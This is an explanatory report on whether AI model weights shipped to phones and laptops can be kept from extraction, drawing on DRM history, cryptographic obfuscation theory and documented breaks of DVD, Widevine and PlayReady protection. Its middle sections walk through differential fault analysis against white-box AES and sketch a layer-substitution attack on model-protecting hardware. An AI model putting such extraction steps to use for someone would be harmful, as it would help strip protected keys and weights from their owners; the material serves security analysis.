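# What software copy protection teaches about shipping AI model weights to devices

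## What it means to hide something on a device the attacker owns

Copy protection is technology meant to let customers use a work on their own machines without being able to copy it. Film studios, game publishers and app makers have relied on it for decades, and it is often called digital rights management (DRM). Some AI developers now have the same problem, because they ship models that run on a customer's phone, laptop or server and don't want the customer to copy them.

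The weights are the part of a language model worth taking. A model is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights (also called parameters) are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets their values, often at great expense. They are then stored in a file, which ordinary software called an inference program reads to do the arithmetic. Anyone who has both the file and the program can run the model without the developer's permission. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests. Taking the weights off a device, or taking a key that unlocks them, is called extraction. In distillation, by contrast, someone trains a new model on the old one's answers without using its weights.

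The models that companies put on consumer devices are no longer tiny. In June 2026 Apple presented its third generation of on-device models: AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at any one time. The entire larger model is stored in the device's flash storage. At that point only three iPhone models could run it (Metz, 2026, *Only 3 iPhones are getting the best version of Siri AI*), but it has since reached Macs as well. Apple keeps its most capable models on servers. In April, Google's Android Developers Blog (2026) reported that Gemini Nano, its model for phones, had reached over 140 million devices. The Chrome browser also downloads about 4 GB of Gemini Nano models to desktop computers (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*).

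### What the customer receives

A model that runs on a server can send the customer answers without sending the weights, but when it runs on the customer's device, everything needed to produce the answer has to be there, including the weights. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) used only a Mac's built-in monitoring tools to observe Core Advanced running. All 20 billion parameters are stored in a single 4.95 GB file, at about two bits per parameter. One process screens the request, and another runs the model, keeping 636 MiB of weights loaded and reading more blocks from the file as the prompt requires.

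Encrypting such a file helps less than one might expect, because a processor can't ordinarily multiply by an encrypted number. The device must therefore hold the key, a program that applies it and, at least for a moment, the decrypted weights, all of which the device's owner controls.

This is the basic difficulty of DRM, as Doctorow (2004) explains in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*. Ordinary cryptography involves a sender, a recipient and an eavesdropper, but in DRM the recipient and the eavesdropper are the same person. A studio that sells a film on disc has to give the buyer the scrambled film, the method for unscrambling it and the key, because nobody will buy a disc that doesn't play. The buyer is also the person the studio suspects of wanting to copy the film.

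The cryptographer Schneier had made much the same argument five years earlier in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999), when free programs for removing DVD encryption appeared. The DVD cipher was weak, but Schneier thought a strong one would have failed too. Someone with good debugging tools can work out the algorithm, find the key, or wait until the player has decrypted the film and save the result.

Schneier allowed one exception. If decryption and display both happen inside tamperproof hardware, the attacker has nothing to attach a debugger to. Schneier called such hardware "largely a myth" and expected someone to get past it sooner or later. The exception deserves more attention for weights than it got for films, because weights can stay inside the hardware while only the model's answers come out. A film has to come out for people to see it, and a camera pointed at the screen will capture it.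 A trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the main operating system cannot read, could therefore in principle suit a model better than a film, though the hardware may not be good enough in practice.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and what it leaves open

The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

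Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, and explicitly excluded the key. His third requirement covers the key, which correspondents should be able to remember without written notes and change whenever they like. He reasoned that an army that gives many officers the same codebook puts it at risk whenever any of them fights, even if they are all loyal.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took the same pessimistic view in his mathematical theory of ciphers, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy has whatever equipment is needed to intercept and record the signal. Shannon's maxim is usually shortened to "the enemy knows the system".

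These rules require that a system stay secure even if its mechanism becomes known, which is possible as long as the key stays secret. A bank can use a cipher that any student can look up, because the student doesn't have the bank's keys. The rules don't require designers to publish everything or prove that hiding a mechanism is pointless, though people sometimes cite them that way.

A client-side scheme, meaning any protection that must work on a device its owner fully controls, cannot meet Kerckhoffs's condition by cryptography alone. The key is on the device, so the scheme depends on the attacker not knowing where it is or how the program disguises it. Those are facts about the mechanism, the kind of secret Kerckhoffs told the army not to depend on. A stronger cipher doesn't help, because the attacker will look for the key instead of attacking the cipher.

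Obscurity can still make an attack take more work, which may justify using it. But protection can't depend on it, because it stops helping once somebody has done that work. Early estimates of how long that takes were short. Schneier thought that disguising the software delayed attackers by "a couple of extra weeks", while Doctorow spoke of minutes or days and only rarely months. Neither estimate was based on measurement, and both came from people arguing against DRM.

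### One leak serves everyone

The best-known analysis of what happens after a break came from inside the industry. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), worked at Microsoft, which was investing heavily in DRM at the time. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share digital content, from file-sharing services to discs passed around a dormitory. (The word has since come to mean hidden websites.) Their argument rests on three assumptions:

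1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. Among thousands or millions of anonymous customers there will be a few experts, and one of them will get past the protection, unless the work leaked before anyone protected it. Under the other two assumptions, the copy then reaches everyone who wants it. DRM can only slow a copy's entry into the network and has no effect on a copy that is already there. Doctorow pointed out that ordinary users therefore don't need to know how to break the protection, only how to search for a file that someone cleverer has already unlocked.

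Biddle and colleagues also coined the term "break once, break everywhere" to describe how badly a DRM system fails. A system is weak in this sense if an attack on one customer's copy of the software also works on all the others, and strong if what the attacker learned from one copy is useless elsewhere. A related phrase, "break once, run everywhere", refers to the stolen work, which runs on any machine once someone has removed its protection. Even if every phone has its own key and obfuscation, so that breaking one teaches an attacker nothing about the next, an attacker needs to break only one if they all hold the same model weights. Varying keys and obfuscation between devices protects the next release but does little for a model that is already out.

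They concluded that the effectiveness of DRM depends on how copies spread, a less sweeping claim than the one they are known for. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached every interested person instantly, but even weak DRM would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, since each group would have to break it afresh. Real networks lie between these extremes, where the speed of copying matters. They also gave DRM more credit for delay than Schneier did, writing that existing systems typically held for months to years. But they added that hardly anyone had wanted the content those systems protected. The one system protecting valuable content, DVD, was broken soon after storage and bandwidth made it practical to share films.

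Most of this carries over to weights. A 5 GB file was a serious burden to download in 2002 and is now routine. Interest in copying is less certain, because a stolen model competes with models that anyone may download for free, and Google has built the next Gemini Nano on Gemma 4, which is itself an open model. A copy of Core Advanced would also need an inference program that can handle Apple's unusual design, whereas a copied film plays on any screen. Writing that program would be a real nuisance for the first thief, though again only one person has to do it.

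Weights also differ from films in a way that is worse for the developer. A studio loses money on a leak when many people get the copy, but an AI developer may care most about a single recipient, such as a rival or a hostile government. That recipient doesn't need a darknet if it can extract the weights itself.

### The arithmetic of many owners

A short calculation shows how much depends on the number of owners. Suppose N people each hold a copy, and each has probability p of extracting the weights over some period, independently of the others. One owner fails with probability 1 − p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

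1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so what counts is the product pN, the expected number of successful extractions.

| Owners | Chance for each owner | Chance of at least one extraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million devices | 1 in 10 million | 99.995% |
| 100 million devices | 1 in 100 million | 63% |
| 100 million devices | 1 in 1 billion | 9.5% |
| 20 business partners | 1 in 10 | 88% |
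| 20 business partners | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 20 business partners | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

To bring the overall risk down to 1%, a developer with twenty partners needs to limit the risk from each one to about one in 2,000, which is demanding but imaginable. A developer with a hundred million devices needs to limit the risk from each device to about one in ten billion, less than the chance of picking one particular person at random from everyone alive. A hundred million devices is a realistic number, somewhat below Google's own count for Gemini Nano.

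The formula treats all owners as alike, although nearly everyone with a phone has no chance of extracting anything. Suppose only ten of the hundred million owners are capable and willing, and each has a 30% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 97%. Spreading the same expected number of successes evenly over all the owners gives 95%, so the simplification hardly matters here. Selling to the general public is dangerous because it gives a device to those ten people, whoever they are.

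Independence is the shakier assumption. If every device shares one hidden flaw, the owners' chances of success are not independent. The chance of an extraction is the chance that somebody finds the flaw, which may be much lower than the formula suggests. But once somebody finds it, every device is vulnerable at once, which security engineers call a class break.

The case of twenty partners also differs in kind. Biddle and colleagues left military, industrial and personal secrets out of their argument because owners don't distribute such secrets widely. They also expected piracy to threaten sales to corporations less, since most firms try to stay within the law and police their own networks. A developer knows who its partners are, and can write contracts with them and inspect their security. But p for a partner has to cover every employee with administrator access and every intruder who gets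 into the partner's network, so one in a hundred over a few years may well be optimistic.

### Who is trying to get in

How large p is depends on the attacker, and it helps to separate four kinds.

Casual users have neither the skill nor the patience to extract anything, so almost any protection stops them until a copy is available for download.

Skilled hobbyists have debugging tools, free time and sometimes a wish to be first. Many hold back for legal or ethical reasons. Simon clearly could have gone further on that Mac, but Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, and Simon didn't open any model files or attach a debugger. Terms like these lower p, though not to zero for everyone. Hobbyists are the attackers most likely to publish what they find.

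A company can buy the same phone in a shop and pay a team to extract the model from it. The main deterrent is the law, though it would also be awkward to build a product on a model whose origin the company can't explain. If it takes the model anyway, it has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may never find out.

States are the hardest attackers to defend against. A foreign court has little power over an intelligence service, which can pay for laboratory work on the chips themselves or place someone inside one of the twenty partners. The service also would not publish the weights. Probably no state would make this effort for a model that sorts notifications on a phone, when free models are about as good. The effort would be much easier to justify for a frontier model on a partner's servers.

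Defenders of DRM have usually replied that it only needs to stop ordinary people, or to stop everyone for a while. Some authorities made a similar case for ciphers in 1883, arguing that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs disagreed. Some messages keep their value for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. The usual answer was to change the key often, but Kerckhoffs doubted that an army could count on doing so through a long campaign.

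A developer who ships weights has to settle the same dispute over whether any client-side scheme can do more than delay extraction. If none can, the developer also has to decide whether protecting a launch window, the period just after release, is a sensible goal.

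## What cryptographic theory says about hiding a secret inside a program

Encrypting a model's weights replaces the problem of hiding the weights with the problem of hiding the key inside the program that uses it. Cryptographers have studied whether anything in a program can be hidden from someone who has a copy of it, and they have proved some of their answers. Obfuscation is their term for rewriting a program so that it still works but is hard to understand.

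### The ideal and its counterexample

An ideal obfuscator, called a virtual black-box obfuscator, would turn a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and isn't unreasonably larger or slower. Anything someone could efficiently work out from O(P), they could also work out by submitting inputs to P and seeing only the outputs. A customer who received a language model in this form would learn no more about its weights than a user of a chat service does.

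Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, which they first presented in 2001, proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their counterexample uses something that is possible with code but not with a box, namely giving it to another program as input. Pick two random strings of k bits, α and β, and write two small programs:

- C takes a string x. It outputs β if x = α, and otherwise a string of zeros.
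- D takes a program. It runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only query C and D learns essentially nothing. C returns zeros for every input except α, and with k = 128 a random guess hits α about once in 3 × 10^38 tries. D returns 0 unless its input is a program that turns α into β, and writing such a program without knowing the two strings is just as hard. To them, C looks the same as a program that always returns zeros.

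Someone who holds the code can run D on C and get a 1, whereas running D on the dummy gives a 0. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated C must still turn α into β and the obfuscated D must still check for that. So someone with the code can learn a fact that someone with only the box can't.

Barak and colleagues extended the result to a single program by joining C and D, with an extra input bit to choose which one runs. The attacker splits the combined program and gives the C half to the D half as input. The proof also covers programs with a fixed input length, though these take more work because the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D. The strongest form of the result shows that for some functions, anyone holding any program that computes them can rebuild the original source code, although queries alone reveal practically nothing about it.

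This rules out a universal obfuscator, even one that has unlimited computing time or whose obfuscated programs occasionally make mistakes. Under widely believed assumptions, the result holds even for constant-depth threshold circuits, a very restricted class of programs. These circuits are closely related to neural networks, since a threshold gate adds up its inputs and switches on above a cutoff, much like an artificial neuron. So being a neural network doesn't guarantee that a program can be obfuscated securely.

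But the theorem doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a language model has no obvious reason to behave like C and D. Some functions are easy to obfuscate. If someone can reconstruct a function exactly from queries, query access already reveals all its secrets, so publishing the reconstruction counts as a perfect obfuscation. Cryptographers have also built provably secure obfuscators for a few narrow tasks, such as checking an input against one secret value. *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, which presented an early scheme for hiding keys in DRM software, said that results like Barak's were no roadblock to practical solutions, which was correct as a matter of logic.

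### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their proof doesn't rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator achieves iO if, whenever two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of the two an obfuscated program came from.

*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple but hopelessly slow way to hide which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. The method lists every program of the given size that computes the same function, then outputs the first in alphabetical order. The result is the same for both starting programs, so it can't reveal which one was used. The difficulty is getting the same effect efficiently.

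The definition of iO implies that it hides as much as any other efficient obfuscator could, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts this result, which is due to Goldwasser and Rothblum. Suppose another method hides a model's weights well. Applying iO to that method's output can't reveal more than the output already did. The output also computes the same function as the original model, so if the original is padded to the same size, nobody can tell the two apart after iO is applied to each. Applying iO to the padded original must therefore hide the weights just as well.

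A neural network has many equivalent versions. If a developer reorders the neurons in a layer and rearranges their connections to match, the weights change places but the answers stay the same, apart from rounding. If the answers matched exactly, iO would hide which version the developer had trained. It would also protect the weights as well as any software of similar size could, but they might still be recoverable, because nobody has shown that any software can hide them.

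For years, every proposed construction of iO depended on an assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Two are that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when they contain errors, which are small but everywhere in one assumption and large but rare in the other. Another concerns a type of algebraic group already common in cryptography. The last is that very simple circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. If all four hold in a strong enough form, iO exists for every program of feasible size.

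All four assumptions remain unproved. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers had become more worried about such assumptions after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results.

### What it would cost

When the Jain, Lin and Sahai result appeared, Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called it an amazing piece of theory that was "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) gives a worse estimate. It puts the running time of the provably secure designs above λ^10, where λ is a security setting of typically 100 or 120, so the total is at least 10^20. According to the sequel, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A language model is also a large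 program. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 3 billion multiplications, or very roughly a trillion logic gates, to produce one token (a word or part of a word).

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) is the most active attempt to reduce the computation iO requires. Most iO designs start from functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Converting that into iO used to require nesting the encryption procedure inside itself for every bit of input. Diamond iO replaces this step with matrix multiplications, which the team estimates are at least 2^118 times faster. The step now takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time. The total is still infeasible because of decryption, which dominates it, and the June 2026 revision still opens by saying that iO "remains far from practical".

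Diamond iO also relies on newer and less tested assumptions, and the software lags behind the theory. In July 2025, Suegami said in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)* that the implementation hid a single built-in key, not a whole program. The goal in the project's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, is to obfuscate a program that accepts at least 64 bits of input, about eight letters of text. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) are more hopeful in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, where they describe the missing pieces as "technically concrete" if the assumptions hold. Buterin can imagine an obfuscated program that takes a day to run on a powerful graphics processor. That would be fast enough for some purposes but far too slow for a chatbot.

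Local mixing, an approach that needs less computation, adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small pieces with equivalent ones. No one has proved that breaking it would require solving a known hard problem. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls it a "wild and risky bet" and notes that many similar attempts have failed.

### Copying the program whole

Even if a developer could ship a perfectly obfuscated model without this overhead, the device's owner could still copy the file to another machine and run it there.

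*On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues, 2020) describes DRM software that contains a hidden decryption key. Even if users can't extract the key, they can share the entire program with the key still inside. Cryptographers call this code lifting, and the paper concludes that even virtual black-box obfuscation would not prevent it. *White-box Cryptography with Device Binding* cites users redistributing their DRM decryption software as a real-life example.

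The definition of obfuscation guarantees that code lifting works. An obfuscated program must give the same output as the original on every input, whatever machine it runs on. The developer can make it check a serial number, the date or a licence file, but these are all inputs, and someone who copies the program to another machine can supply the same values there. The program can't reliably count its own uses, because restoring an earlier copy also restores the earlier count. For the same reason, Buterin says that an obfuscated program could not handle money by itself.

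Tygar and Yee had also argued that copy protection was impossible on ordinary hardware, but their reason was that the decrypted program has to sit in memory. Perfect obfuscation would remove that weakness but would not stop anyone from copying the program.

Keeping the weights secret and controlling who uses the model are therefore separate goals. Secrecy would still help an AI developer, because a thief who can't read the weights can't easily train the model to stop refusing requests. But the thief can still sell access to the model or distil a new one from its answers, and the developer can't monitor or limit the queries.

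Controlling how a program is used requires something outside the file that the thief can't copy. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) showed that very simple hardware is enough. It uses memory chips that each hold two keys. A chip gives the user whichever key they ask for and never releases the other. The developer encodes the program so that each bit of input has its own chip, with one key for a 0 and another for a 1. The user can run the program on one input of their choice, but not on a second. Anyone can copy the software, but it is useless without the keys.

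At roughly one chip per input bit, a 2,000-character prompt would use up about 16,000 chips, so this is more a proof of principle than a product. In a 2022 blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, Matthew Green attributed the lack of any real one-time programs to their need for special hardware. He described an attempt to build them from hardware already in phones and cloud services. Mukhopadhyay (2025) also turned to hardware to make iO practical.

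Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how researchers used this fact in July 2026 to prove that efficient "unclonable" encryption exists. This doesn't protect weights on a phone, because they are ordinary data and can be copied.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Unlike ordinary encryption, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data and get an encrypted result. A developer could send encrypted weights to a phone, which could run the model without decrypting them.

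But the phone couldn't read the answer. The key that decrypts the answer also decrypts the weights, because the calculation requires both to be encrypted under the same key. If the developer puts that key on the phone, the owner can read the weights, but if the developer keeps it, the phone has to send every answer to the developer for decryption. The developer must then check what the phone sends, since a dishonest owner could submit the encrypted weights as if they were an answer.

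*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a protocol built this way. Many devices jointly train a model that stays encrypted even while each device is working on it. When someone needs to inspect the model, the server adds random noise to an encrypted copy, which the devices must then decrypt jointly.

FHE is much closer to practical use than iO, but still very slow. Most research on it encrypts the user's prompt and leaves the weights readable, because the aim is to protect the user from the server. *FHEON* (2025), for example, mentions encrypted weights as a possible extension but doesn't pursue it. Even with readable weights, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 366 seconds to run a 128-token prompt through the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61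 minutes per token generated by the same model, or about two hours and forty minutes for a 100-token answer. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, also on graphics processors. Encrypting the weights too would require more computation.

Diamond iO contains fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). As Buterin explains, it runs the program in encrypted form and then lets the user decrypt the result, but only if the user has run the correct computation. The means of decrypting is part of the file, so anyone who copies the file can decrypt results in the same way. A developer who wants control has to keep decryption outside the file, and the customer then depends on wherever it is kept for every answer.

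### How much of "can only delay" is proved

If a device's owner controls every input to a model, a copy will run just as well on another machine, and obfuscation does not slow the copying. This follows from what it means for a program to work, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The common claim that client-side schemes can only delay an attacker therefore overstates how well software protects against copying.

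Nobody has proved that software can't keep a model's weights secret. Barak's theorem shows that the secrets in some programs can't be hidden, but language models may not be among those programs. If any efficient obfuscator can hide a model's weights, iO can too, and the work of Jain, Lin and Sahai gives good reason to think that iO exists. The pessimism comes from experience, such as the public contests in 2017 and 2019 in which attackers extracted the hidden key from every program submitted, as Alpirez Bock and colleagues report. The contests are strong evidence against methods practical enough to use, which are the only ones available to a developer shipping a model today, but much weaker evidence about methods that still need too much computation to run.

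Neither argument covers programs that depend on secure hardware. Alpirez Bock and colleagues constructed an encryption scheme whose key an attacker can extract from any software-only version, and showed that the same scheme can be secure if the program needs a particular device to run. Their result assumes both iO and a device that keeps its own secret, and mathematics can't show whether a real chip does that.

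## How the keys to DVDs and streaming video were extracted

Film studios have shipped hidden keys to customers since the 1990s, beginning with the DVD. DVDs are encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each disc holds about 400 copies of the key to its film, each encrypted with a different player key. In 1999 programmers found the barely disguised key in Xing's software player and released DeCSS, a free program for copying films.

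The designers of CSS had planned for a leaked key: future discs could leave out the copy of the disc key that it decrypts. But CSS keys are only 40 bits long, and the cipher is weaker than even that length suggests, so cryptanalysts could soon calculate other players' keys as well. Revoking all those keys would have stopped honest customers' players from playing new discs, and it would not have protected discs already sold.

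Streaming services avoided most of these mistakes. They encrypt video with AES, a standard cipher that nobody can break by trying keys. They send keys over the internet as customers need them, and they can update the software. Attackers have gone after the keys instead of the cipher, as Schneier expected.

### From the server to the screen

The security researcher Buchanan (2024), in *MPEG-CENC*, describes how a typical streaming system works:

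1. The app downloads the encrypted film. The file lists which parts need decrypting and the name of the key, but doesn't contain the key.
2. A program on the device, the content decryption module, sends a licence request that proves its identity.
3. The licence server checks the module and the customer's subscription, then returns the content key in a form that only this module can read.
4. The module decrypts the film, which is still compressed.
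5. A video decoder turns the compressed data into pixels.
6. The device sends the pixels to the screen.

The most widely used system is Google's Widevine, installed on an estimated 5 billion devices. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, worked out how its keys depend on one another. A 128-bit device key protects a larger key that Google's server issues to the device. The larger key unlocks a temporary session key, and further keys calculated from the session key unlock the content key. Anyone who has the device key can therefore unlock each key in turn and decrypt the film.

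Buchanan lists five places to attack such a system, roughly from easiest to hardest:

- Point a camera at the screen. Nothing can prevent this, but the copy is poor.
- Record the signal on the cable to the screen. The cable has its own encryption, which cheap adapters remove. The copy is good, but it has to be compressed again, which costs some quality.
- Take the film between decryption and decoding.
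- Extract the content key.
- Extract the secret that the module uses to prove its identity. The attacker can then replace the module with their own program and request the key to anything their account can play.

The last three give an exact copy of the streamed file. Stealing the module's identity may be the hardest to do the first time, but Buchanan calls it "extremely repeatable" after that. Exact copies of streamed films circulate widely, so people evidently have working methods. Many of these people keep their methods secret, so the published breaks are probably only some of the successful ones.

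### Why the picture depends on the device

Widevine has three security levels. At L1, the keys, decryption and video processing all stay inside secure hardware. At L2, the hardware protects only the keys, and the ordinary processor handles the decrypted video. At L3, ordinary software does everything and has to disguise the keys as well as it can. Patat and colleagues report that Android phones use only L1 and L3.

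Streaming services usually send high-definition video only to L1 devices. The OnePlus 5T phone, for example, couldn't play Netflix in 1080p because it supported only L3 (Android Police). This limits how much a service loses when somebody breaks L3. After one such break, Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that the break affected only low-quality streams.

An AI developer could similarly send its best model only to devices with good secure hardware and a smaller one to the rest. This protects the best model only until someone breaks the hardware on one of those devices, and Qi Zhao broke L1 on some phones in 2021.

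### Hiding an AES key in tables

L3 software has to use a key while the device's owner can watch every step. The usual way to try to hide the key is white-box cryptography. Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot published the first white-box version of AES in 2002, along with a white-box DES scheme for DRM.

AES with a 128-bit key works on 16 bytes at a time, in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed public table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and combines the result with a round key calculated from the main key. In an ordinary program, the round keys sit in memory, where someone with a debugger can find them. The white-box version builds the key into large lookup tables in advance, so the key never appears by itself. Each table also scrambles its results, and the next table undoes the scrambling. Hiding the 16-byte key this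 way typically takes one to four megabytes of tables.

An attacker can use differential fault analysis to extract the key without understanding the tables. The technique comes from attacks on smartcards, where an attacker disturbs the chip during a calculation, which is difficult and may cause the card to destroy itself. With software, the security company Quarkslab explains, an attacker can change a byte in a copy of the program and rerun it as often as they like.

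The attacker runs the program once normally. They then run it again on the same input, but disturb one byte shortly before the last mixing step, which spreads the disturbance to exactly four of the 16 output bytes. In the normal run, each of those four bytes is

O = S(Y) ⊕ K

Here Y is an unknown intermediate value, S is the public substitution table, K is one byte of the last round key, and ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit. The disturbed run gives O′ = S(Y′) ⊕ K. Combining the two outputs cancels the key:

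O ⊕ O′ = S(Y) ⊕ S(Y′)

K has 256 possible values, and each guess implies a value for Y and another for Y′. One byte isn't enough to test a guess, but all four changes came from the same disturbed byte, so the four differences between Y and Y′ must be a combination that one disturbed byte can produce. Of the roughly 4.3 billion ways four bytes can differ, a single disturbed byte can cause only 1,020 (four possible positions times 255 possible changes). A wrong guess at the four key bytes therefore passes the test only about once in 4 million tries, which leaves roughly 1,000 candidates out of 4.3 billion.

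A second fault in the same place usually leaves only the correct candidate. After eight faults, two for each of the four groups, the attacker has the whole last round key and can calculate the main key from it, because the steps that produce round keys can be reversed.

In practice the attacker needs many more runs, because most changes hit the wrong place. Quarkslab extracted the key from one public test program in 5.3 seconds on a laptop, using about 420 runs. An implementation of Chow's design took five minutes and 34,500 runs, or two to three seconds once Quarkslab knew which part of the program to disturb. The attack failed on a design by Xiao and Lai, but Quarkslab couldn't tell whether the design was sound or the programming language had made it awkward to attack.

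The attack works only if the attacker can run the program repeatedly on the same input and see its output unscrambled. Software that decrypts model weights would normally allow both, because the inference program expects ordinary numbers. The developer could leave the weights scrambled and write an inference program that works on them directly, but then that program would contain the secret.

### Four breaks of L3

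In January 2019 Buchanan announced having "100% broken" Widevine L3 through fault analysis, after "a few evenings of work" with free tools. Android Police reported that Buchanan considered this a design flaw rather than a bug. Google could make the attack harder by adding obfuscation, with some loss of speed, but couldn't rule it out. Google did fix the weakness, and KrebsOnSecurity noted that Buchanan hadn't released any exploit code before then.

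The next public break, in October 2020, did come with code. *Widevine L3 Decryptor* was an extension for Chrome on Windows that displayed the content keys as they arrived. Its stated purpose was to show that obfuscation, anti-debugging tricks and white-box cryptography all fail eventually. For up to seven months, copying a film at L3 quality required little more than installing the extension. Google had copies of the code taken down and updated Widevine, and by 31 May 2021 the extension no longer worked.

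Patat and colleagues found the L3 device key on Android without attacking the cipher. However well the L3 software disguises its code, it has to load the key into memory in readable form at some point. They could find it there because it sits in a block of data with a recognisable format. They had learned how the system works from the L1 version, whose code was not obfuscated and contained helpful debugging messages. An AI developer could make the same mistake by obfuscating one version of its inference program and relying on hardware alone to protect another.

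The most detailed account of a break is more recent. *Revisiting Widevine L3* (Custodio Romero, 2025) presented an attack on an old Android version, and Neodyme's *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3* describes the work. Custodio Romero had no practical experience with fault analysis and learned it from Quarkslab's explanation. Getting the software to run in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, took most of the time. Finding the cipher was "surprisingly easy" despite the obfuscation, because a plot of memory use over time showed the repeating rounds of AES. The cipher looked like an ordinary fast version of AES inside obfuscated code, without the protection of a white-box design.

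Fewer than ten faults revealed parts of the key, and more faults completed it. Custodio Romero could then decrypt the device key and everything that depends on it. The software dated from April 2018, so we can infer little about current versions from its weaknesses. But the case shows how much published explanations and free tools help the next attacker. By 2025 one person could learn the method from a blog post and use an existing program to calculate the key.

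### DeCENC and the danger of decrypting anything

Buchanan's *MPEG-CENC* also presents DeCENC, an attack that makes the module decrypt the content, so the attacker doesn't need to extract the key. It exploits a weakness in a file format that many DRM systems share. Files in this format are encrypted but not authenticated, so the module can't check whether somebody has rearranged them.

Video formats allow a frame to contain raw pixels, which the decoder passes to the screen unchanged. The attacker builds a new video with pieces of the encrypted film in place of those pixels. The module decrypts them as usual, and the screen shows what looks like random noise. Each shade of grey in the noise corresponds to one byte, so a clean recording of the screen is enough to rebuild the original compressed film exactly.

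Buchanan demonstrated this on a small test video with a simple stand-in for DRM, and made no claims about any commercial system. Some measures make the attack harder, but the lasting solution is to add authentication to the format, which Buchanan expects to take a long time.

A similar attack might work on a badly designed system for protecting models. If secure hardware decrypts and runs whatever layers it receives, an attacker could keep one encrypted layer, replace the layers around it with ones that pass their input through unchanged, and work out the weights from the outputs. To prevent this, the hardware has to check a signature covering the whole model and the program that runs it.

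### Microsoft's PlayReady

PlayReady is Microsoft's equivalent of Widevine. Its software version on Windows relies on white-box cryptography, checks on the programs that handle the film, and Warbird, a Microsoft tool that encrypts and obfuscates programs. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* describes how a one-person research lab got past all of these in about nine months, after six months of earlier work on PlayReady in 2022.

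The lab found two ways to get content keys. The first relies on a short period during playback when Windows disguises the key by combining it with a fixed number. Anyone who knows the number can undo the disguise, and the lab found only two such numbers in all the Windows versions it tested, one for Windows 10 and another for Windows 11. The second is to reconstruct the key from the white-box tables, which have to stay in memory for as long as the film plays. Two further attacks extracted the last item on Buchanan's list, the private keys that a PlayReady client uses to identify itself and read its licences.

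The streaming services didn't clearly confirm or deny that the content keys were real, but there is good evidence that they were. Each licence carries a signature, and the key for checking it arrives in the same encrypted package as the content key. The signature keys the lab extracted matched the signatures on licences from Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max, Canal+ Online and Sky Showtime. Amazon said it had no evidence that anyone had used the technique against Prime Video.

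Hardware DRM didn't necessarily prevent copying, because users could switch it off on Windows and none of the services tested required it. The lab could therefore decrypt a 1080p film that had only software protection. Revocation didn't help much either. A compromised certificate from a Canal+ set-top box was revoked in August 2024, two years after the lab had reported it. The lab got its copying program working again in less than an hour with an identity taken from Windows, which the Canal+ server accepted because all PlayReady clients share one root of trust. The last regular update of Windows 10, in October 2025, still used the same fixed number to disguise content keys.

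### Where things stand in 2026

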